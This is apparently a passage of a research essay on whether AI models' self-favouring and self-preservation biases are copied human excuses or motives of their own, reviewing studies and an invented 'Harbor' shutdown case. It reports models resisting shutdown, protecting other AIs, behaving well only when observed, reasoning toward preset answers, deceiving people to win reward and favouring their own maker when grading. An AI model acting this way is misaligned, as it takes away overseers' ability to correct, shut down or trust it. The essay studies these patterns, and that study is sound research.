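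More dramatic prompts produce stronger reactions. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), Qwen3-8B made risky choices in 8.2% of cases at first. The rate rose to 14.6% with a reminder of the model's intrinsic value, 17.5% with a prompt about long-term interests, and 46.4% with a prompt stating that the model's mission came first and that shutdown would leave it unable to help anyone. The last prompt raised the stakes, but it also included an instruction to complete the mission and reads like a scene from science fiction, so three of the four accounts could explain the increase.

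### Teaching a model what "I" means

Tests with false identity cues have already shown that many models favour whichever name the prompt gives them. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) instead changed identity by training copies of five open models, each on one of five definitions of "I": the model's weights, the running process, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. Each definition came with 1,200 questions and answers, and a filter removed anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

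The models then had to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these five things. Models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 52 points for the running process and between 8 and 27 points for the other three. In 14 of 20 comparisons, models became less likely to reject a proposal to end something they did not identify with.

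The models seem to have protected whatever they had learned to call "I". The "weights" models approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, and in 18% when the replacement was unrelated. This is strong evidence against the models having a single built-in thing that they protect.

The source of the reluctance is less clear. The training text specified when "I" would end, but did not describe ending as bad. The models could have learned that ending is bad from human writing, in which people nearly always resist their own end, or from earlier post-training. The reluctance would also be consistent with an interest in "me, whoever I am", as were the results with the false identity cues. Hao and Ho trained each model once and measured choices in hypothetical scenarios, so the result may not apply to real decisions.

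### Before and after post-training

Row (d) remains untested because data interventions so far have changed text about AI or partisan groups, not text in which people excuse their own faults. There is only indirect evidence on row (e).

The LessWrong replication measured how often OLMo-3-7B protected other AIs at three points in its post-training. The summed rates of four kinds of misbehaviour barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but copying files fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. The model already protected other AIs after the first step of post-training, which is consistent with an origin in pretraining, but that step could also have created the tendency. Testing the base model would have settled this, but it can't use the software tools that the tasks require.

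*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compares base models with post-trained ones. In all 25 models tested, 11 of them base models, it found an internal direction that separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions without it. The direction separated them about as well in base models as in post-trained ones, so Tagliabue, Dung and Berg think it emerges in pretraining. In conversations, the direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. A model may therefore not need post-training to represent something as bad for the speaker.

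However, a model can represent harm to itself without avoiding it. When the researchers strengthened this direction in larger Qwen 2.5 models, the models often chose to delete their own weights, as well as users' photos.

Later training can produce self-protection when developers aim for it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that argue against shutdown. In 36 new scenarios, the models that had seen the most explicit first-person reasons argued hardest for their own continuation. So if a gap appears in the assistant but not in the base model, it could simply come from the post-training data.

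### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Other experiments use probes to look for rationalization inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its internal activity. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers A without the hint and B with it, then defends B in its reasoning without mentioning the hint. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, though the model need not want B in any sense. Probes detected these cases before the models wrote any reasoning, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than a version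 of GPT-5 that read the full text.

In one of these models, a probe identified the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and returned to 95% near the end. The hint seems to have become important again as the model approached its conclusion, though it never appeared in the written argument.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models on yes-or-no questions. Probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC of at least 0.81 on three kinds of question and often close to 1. They did worse on logic problems (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most. The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the other answer. In one case, a model changed its answer about a sports sentence and supported the new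 answer by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same pattern in decisions about using software tools. At the strongest setting, their intervention reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first, depending on the model and test. One model had correctly answered that it couldn't play the song "Baby Shark" because its only tool set the volume. After the intervention, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

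A probe of this kind might show that the model in the Harbor example had settled on an exception before it wrote about the busy week. That would be good evidence that the busy week was a rationalization. But it would not show why the model had settled early, because a copied habit, an interest, a trained preference or an accident of wording could each have that effect. In the experiments above, the cause was often a hint or an intervention by the researchers, and the models had nothing to gain from claiming that Messi plays basketball.

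The way the probes are trained also limits what they can show. Mirtaheri and Belkin labelled each case by comparing a model's answers with and without the hint. A probe for self-favouring would need labels from matched cases, so it would learn to predict the exception gap and not its cause. The researchers also don't know which features their probes use, or whether those features help cause the behaviour.

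Probes could still help if testers combined them with row (a). Testers could train a probe on the clerk's excuses and check whether it also detects the model's own. If it did, the two kinds of excuse would probably share a mechanism, which would be evidence of a common habit. This wouldn't be proof, since a model with an interest of its own could use the same mechanism to argue for itself.

### What can spoil the tests

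A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. In the replacement scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured itself in only about 13% of its answers, and 42.6% of its answers mentioned its conflict of interest or something similar. It may have favoured itself so rarely because it was fair, or because it recognised the purpose of the test. DeepSeek-R1 used such language in 10.1% of its answers and favoured itself about half the time.

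Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure this problem by changing the internal activity linked to noticing a test. In a Llama-based model, suppressing that activity barely changed the rate of self-favouring, from 56.7% to 56.2%, while strengthening it lowered the rate to 39.9%. Awareness of being tested can therefore hide the bias, though it probably didn't hide much in that model. It would distort the comparison most if a model recognised tests about itself more easily than tests about clerks, because that would shrink only one of the two gaps.

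Post-training against self-favouring talk has a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in its own favour in 3.7% of replacement scenarios and against itself in 23.7%, an exception gap of about −20 points. The other models in that breakdown almost never reversed against themselves. If a model like Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 28 points when writing as a clerk, it might have copied the human bias and then learned to suppress it in its own case. But the clerk's excuses would show only that the model knows how people behave, and it could instead have learned to suppress an interest of its own.

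Some tests no longer produce any misbehaviour. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a small study on LessWrong, repeated well-known scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or let someone die. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never did anything harmful, so changing the stakes or the role could not have reduced their harmful behaviour. Tests with milder choices may be more informative, since a chat version of GPT-5.2 favoured itself in 61.3% of the replacement scenarios.

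Several causes can also act together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of self-preservation and concluded that role-playing, taking on a persona and following instructions remain possible explanations. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in a Google DeepMind test, such scheming almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the model's goals. But the prompts in the original experiments on protecting other AIs didn't stress goals, so that emphasis can't be the only cause.

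If the effects of several causes add up, a tester can vary them all at once and still estimate each one. They did add up in one part of the token experiment, where Gemini 3.8 Flash switched 0.39 tokens earlier when the beneficiary was a human and another 0.67 earlier when the tokens stood for money, for a total change of 1.06. The causes of a model's excuses may not add up this way. For example, an instruction to complete a mission might matter only when the model expects a shutdown to stop it from doing so.

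Finally, the companies behind the leading assistants keep most of their training data and base models private. Outsiders can change a prompt, but they can't remove human excuses from Claude's pretraining data or test its base model on the Harbor cases. They can do both with small open models, which don't need software tools to write a ruling on Harbor. But a small model may not understand whose case it is judging. In the replacement scenarios, some small models had low rates of self-favouring because they treated "your model" as just another system. A base model could have a gap of zero for the same reason.

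## If the bias was copied, could it still be an interest of the model's own?

A copied bias could still be an interest of the model's own. A model that learned its excuses from people may have learned wants from them too, and a want can be real even if it began as imitation. But a copied excuse can also be just a habit of speech, and current models show signs of both wants and habits. If there is a motive, it is unclear whether it belongs to the Assistant, to the network that produces the Assistant, or to nothing capable of having interests.

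### Why copying seems to rule out a motive

The imitation account and the interest account look like rivals because of an argument that people often leave unstated:

1. Copying from human text explains why the model favours itself.
2. If copying explains a behaviour, the behaviour needs no motive.
3. So the model has no motive for favouring itself.

Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion goes too far. If rain explains why the lawn is wet, we don't need to suppose that the sprinkler was on, but it may have been. At most, the premises show that the model's excuses are not evidence of a motive.

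The second premise also confuses a habit's origin with its current function. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper both evolved from the forelimb of an ancestor that walked on land. That ancestry explains how the bones are arranged, but not what either limb is for. Marks and colleagues use forelimbs as an analogy for post-training, which they expect to adapt a model's existing characters rather than build new ones. Post-training could similarly put a copied excuse to a new use.

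People also acquire motives by imitation. A new lawyer may at first talk about becoming a partner only because everyone at the firm does, and a few years later want it badly. The ambition is her own even though she picked it up from her colleagues.

A text predictor may even need to learn about motives to copy people well. Marks and colleagues describe a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires representing what both characters believe and want. A model that had only memorised common excuses would be worse at predicting what someone like David does.

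However, a novelist can understand a villain's ambition without sharing it. A debate about whether language models can represent the world helps to show how much this objection matters. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject some critics' argument that models can't do so because training rewards them only for predicting words. One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers using probes could still read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

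Training a model only to predict text doesn't limit it to storing text. Keeping track of the Othello board helps a model predict the next move, and representing David's ambition helps it predict David's behaviour. But it is much less obvious how having an ambition of its own would help a model predict anything. The Othello example therefore makes it plausible that models represent human motives, but not that pretraining gives them motives of their own.

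### Three things a motive should do

Someone who accepts all this can still defend a narrower second premise, that copying is enough to explain the bias as long as the model does nothing that simple repetition wouldn't do. A motive should have at least three effects beyond repetition. The model should favour itself more when it has more to lose, try another excuse when the first one fails, and keep favouring itself when the wording changes but the situation doesn't.

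Imagine two models that both have a 30-point exception gap in the Harbor example. Echo has learned that people under review often mention a busy week, and repeats this when a prompt looks like a review. Fixer looks for whatever argument will keep it online. The company now changes the case in several ways, always making the same change for the model and for the other agent. The invented results are exception gaps in percentage points:

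| Version of the case | Echo | Fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Offline until an engineer's review | 30 | 30 |
| Offline for ten minutes | 30 | 5 |
| Permanent deletion | 30 | 60 |
| A new rule says that busy weeks are no excuse | 0 | 28 |
| The same facts in a spreadsheet, not a memo | 4 | 30 |

Under the new rule, a busy week no longer justifies an exception, but Echo still mentions it. Fixer instead argues that the security check was faulty or that the backup agent isn't ready. Echo's gap also nearly disappears when the facts are in a spreadsheet, because the prompt no longer resembles the passages from which Echo learned the excuse.

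Echo's behaviour can be explained without a motive. Fixer's is harder to explain that way, but it could still be a thorough copy of human behaviour, since people's excuses also respond to the stakes, change when challenged and survive rewording. The three criteria therefore distinguish shallow copying from behaviour that works like a motive, whether or not that behaviour was copied.

Philosophers disagree about whether a bias that works like a motive counts as a desire. Interpretationists hold that a system has desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so they could credit Fixer with a desire to stay online. Representationalists also require an internal state that plays the role of the desire. Goldstein and Levinstein say nearly every theory requires some robust disposition to act, and consider the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

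### How current models compare

Real models sometimes adapt their means as Fixer does. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

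In one run, the good cause would win if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its assumptions to get 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, then stopped. It repeatedly described the estimate as honest in its reasoning.

Another test asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 out of 100 and a nightclub at 20.5. It could use a tool that gave the current time to a millionth of a second, but it decided how to interpret the number only after calling the tool. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but the model used a different rule and chose the mountain again.

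The bias was much weaker when the models had less leeway. The correlation between GPT-5.5's ratings and its supposedly random choices was 0.82 without tools, 0.53 with the clock and only 0.14 with a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally means the first option. This resembles Kunda's account of the limits on people's motivated reasoning.

But the models had nothing to gain from a donation or a hike, so these results are evidence of something like a goal, not of self-interest.

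The evidence on rewording is mixed. The donation bias persisted when the researchers replaced the "good cause" with UNICEF, but the instructions that Claude receives on its public website often reduced it greatly. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models prefer equal splits when dividing money, but that changes such as hiding the social context push them towards maximising the payoff. Hiding the context changes what the choice is about as well as its wording, so even a real preference might shift.

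Models do worst on sensitivity to stakes. In the giraffe experiment, the bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend might have to run 200 metres naked. A motive that depended on the stakes should probably have been weaker there, although this was a check on wording and not a careful test of stakes.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a more direct test. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, which revealed consistent preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer. They then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for competitions in which the winner's sponsor would fund a particular outcome. A panel of AI judges compared the results. Telling the models to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks, but offering an outcome they preferred didn't reliably improve any model's writing on any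 task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives had no detectable effect.

The study had no human comparison, and people don't always write better when more is at stake either. Its outcomes concerned pandas, patients and policies, not the models' own operation. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so some preferences may affect effort in some tasks. Still, a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to what it will put effort into.

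### Whose motive would it be?

There may be nobody who has the motive. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an early view, attributed partly to Shanahan and colleagues (2023), that models can role-play a wide range of characters. One could take this to mean that there is no individual to have an interest, only a model that is very unlike an agent and characters that exist briefly as products of role play. The agent pleading to stay online would then want something only in the sense that a fictional character does, as Hamlet wants revenge.

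The philosopher Jonathan Birch also doubts that anyone persists through a conversation. A model computes each token separately, and he argues that the transcript and the unchanging weights connect these steps too weakly to make a lasting subject. He calls the impression of a single, lasting conversation partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps are connected by much more than the transcript. At each new token, a model retrieves information that it computed at earlier ones. When Llama 3 70B processes token 101, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to the previous 100 tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers), and each link carries 128 numbers. This is a good answer to the claim that the connections are thin, but it doesn't show that the model has an interest, because the same links would be there if it were continuing a weather report.

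Another candidate is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to this character, as we do to David, even if it doesn't make sense for the network. They also ask whether all the system's agency comes from the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred result. They contrast two extreme answers.

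On the first view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and can distort the character to serve them, like an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. On the second view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant. All the goals belong to the character, so the network doesn't use the Assistant for its own ends, any more than the laws of physics use us.

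On one intermediate view, a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks, for example by searching for one that keeps the user engaged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. The earlier example of the pleader and the judge could work the same way.

How the imitation and interest accounts fit together depends on which of these views is right. If the network is only an operating system, the Assistant could have a self-interested motive that the model learned from people, and both accounts would be true. If there is a shoggoth, the excuses might come from human text but serve an interest that does not. If nobody is there, the imitation account could be true on its own.

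One experiment gives some evidence that preferences can affect text the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. When asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

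The preference therefore came from post-training, and it affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues point out that this could be due to either a shoggoth with the same preferences or the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters. They note, as evidence against the shoggoth, that trained models show little sign of coherent goals outside conversations. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

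The Harbor example gives another reason to suspect a human-like character. Going offline until Monday doesn't delete the weights, the conversation in which the model writes its ruling will end soon anyway, and the Assistant remains available in many other conversations. An agent with a task to finish might have a reason to object, but a plea on the model's own behalf makes most sense from a character that sees going offline the way an employee sees suspension. A model could easily have learned that attitude from people.

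### Would the persona survive heavy reinforcement learning?

The blog post *RL creates split personas* argues that, with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. An Assistant that behaves well in ordinary conversations may cheat on a difficult coding task because the two situations bring out personas with different beliefs.

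The post also suggests why such a model would make excuses. A well-behaved model almost never writes that it is about to do something bad, so training can rarely reward that thought. It is more likely to write that the user would approve or that the situation is only a simulation. If cheating then earns a reward, training strengthens the excuse along with the cheating. On this view, strengthening a model's good persona leads to more motivated reasoning, because the model has to reconcile bad behaviour with a good character.

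The post gives an example from Anthropic's report on hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. The organisations vouching for the security of its connections were genuine, but because it didn't recognise them, it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

If this is right, training can turn Echo into Fixer. The model learns the excuse from human text, and reward preserves it because it works. But the excuse would help the model do whatever earned the reward, which need not be ensuring its own survival. The post presents no new experiments and describes its explanation as far from proven.

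*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the persona account fits current models but argues that it probably won't last. Pretraining text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that became one would have to extend the Assistant persona beyond anything in that text. The post also predicts that reinforcement learning will add its own biases. A future model's self-favouring might then come less from human bias than a current model's does.

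Marks and colleagues also think larger-scale post-training could weaken the persona account. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a persona. But in February 2026 they said they had not found the account less useful during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

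### What difference it makes in practice

The source of the bias affects where testers should look for it. If the bias is a shallow habit, it should appear in situations that resemble human excuse-making, such as performance reviews, even when little is at stake. If the Assistant is self-interested, it should favour itself in less familiar situations too, especially when it has a lot to lose. If reward created the bias, it should be strongest in situations like those in training.

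Anthropic has found an example of this last pattern. A comment on *RL creates split personas* quotes the company's August 2026 risk report, which describes how researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on many real examples of cheating for reward. The model sought reward even when that meant deceiving or harming people, but it appeared well behaved when reward wasn't prominent or when seeking it didn't conflict with good behaviour. Asking such a model in ordinary conversation whether it would favour itself might therefore reveal very little.

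The source of the bias also affects which remedy is likely to work. If the bias belongs to a character the model learned from text, different text might change the character, as Tice's team found with stories about well-behaved AI. If certain tasks keep rewarding excuses, better stories may not be enough, and developers would have to fix the rewards. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* makes a similar point about the two extreme views of the network. Improving the persona might be most of what developers need to do if the network is like an operating system, but it would not be enough if something else is in control.

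A copied bias can be just as harmful as a motivated one to the person who relies on the answer. If an unsafe agent stays online, customers' data are at risk whether the model was motivated to keep running or was only repeating what people say in busy weeks.

The same is true of the advice that Betley and colleagues studied, which would be slanted whatever the cause. In their test, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. When the new job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper in terms more favourable to moving when the new job was at Anthropic.

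That cause may not be a habit copied from people. Claude models favoured their own company in this test, OpenAI's models showed no bias towards theirs, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. All of them presumably learned from plenty of text by loyal employees, so differences in later training are a more likely explanation. Similar biases could matter more if companies use models to monitor other models. When Claude Code graded mathematical proofs that all came from one model, it chose those labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%.

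A motivated bias would be harder to remove, though, because banning one excuse would stop Echo but not Fixer. Hiding whose case it is could work against both. In a similar grading test, Betley and colleagues told the AI agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, and the bias disappeared in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Asking more vaguely for a fair assessment worked only for Claude Code. The company in the Harbor example could remove the agents' names and the identity cue before asking for a ruling, but this would fail if the model recognised its own case from the details.
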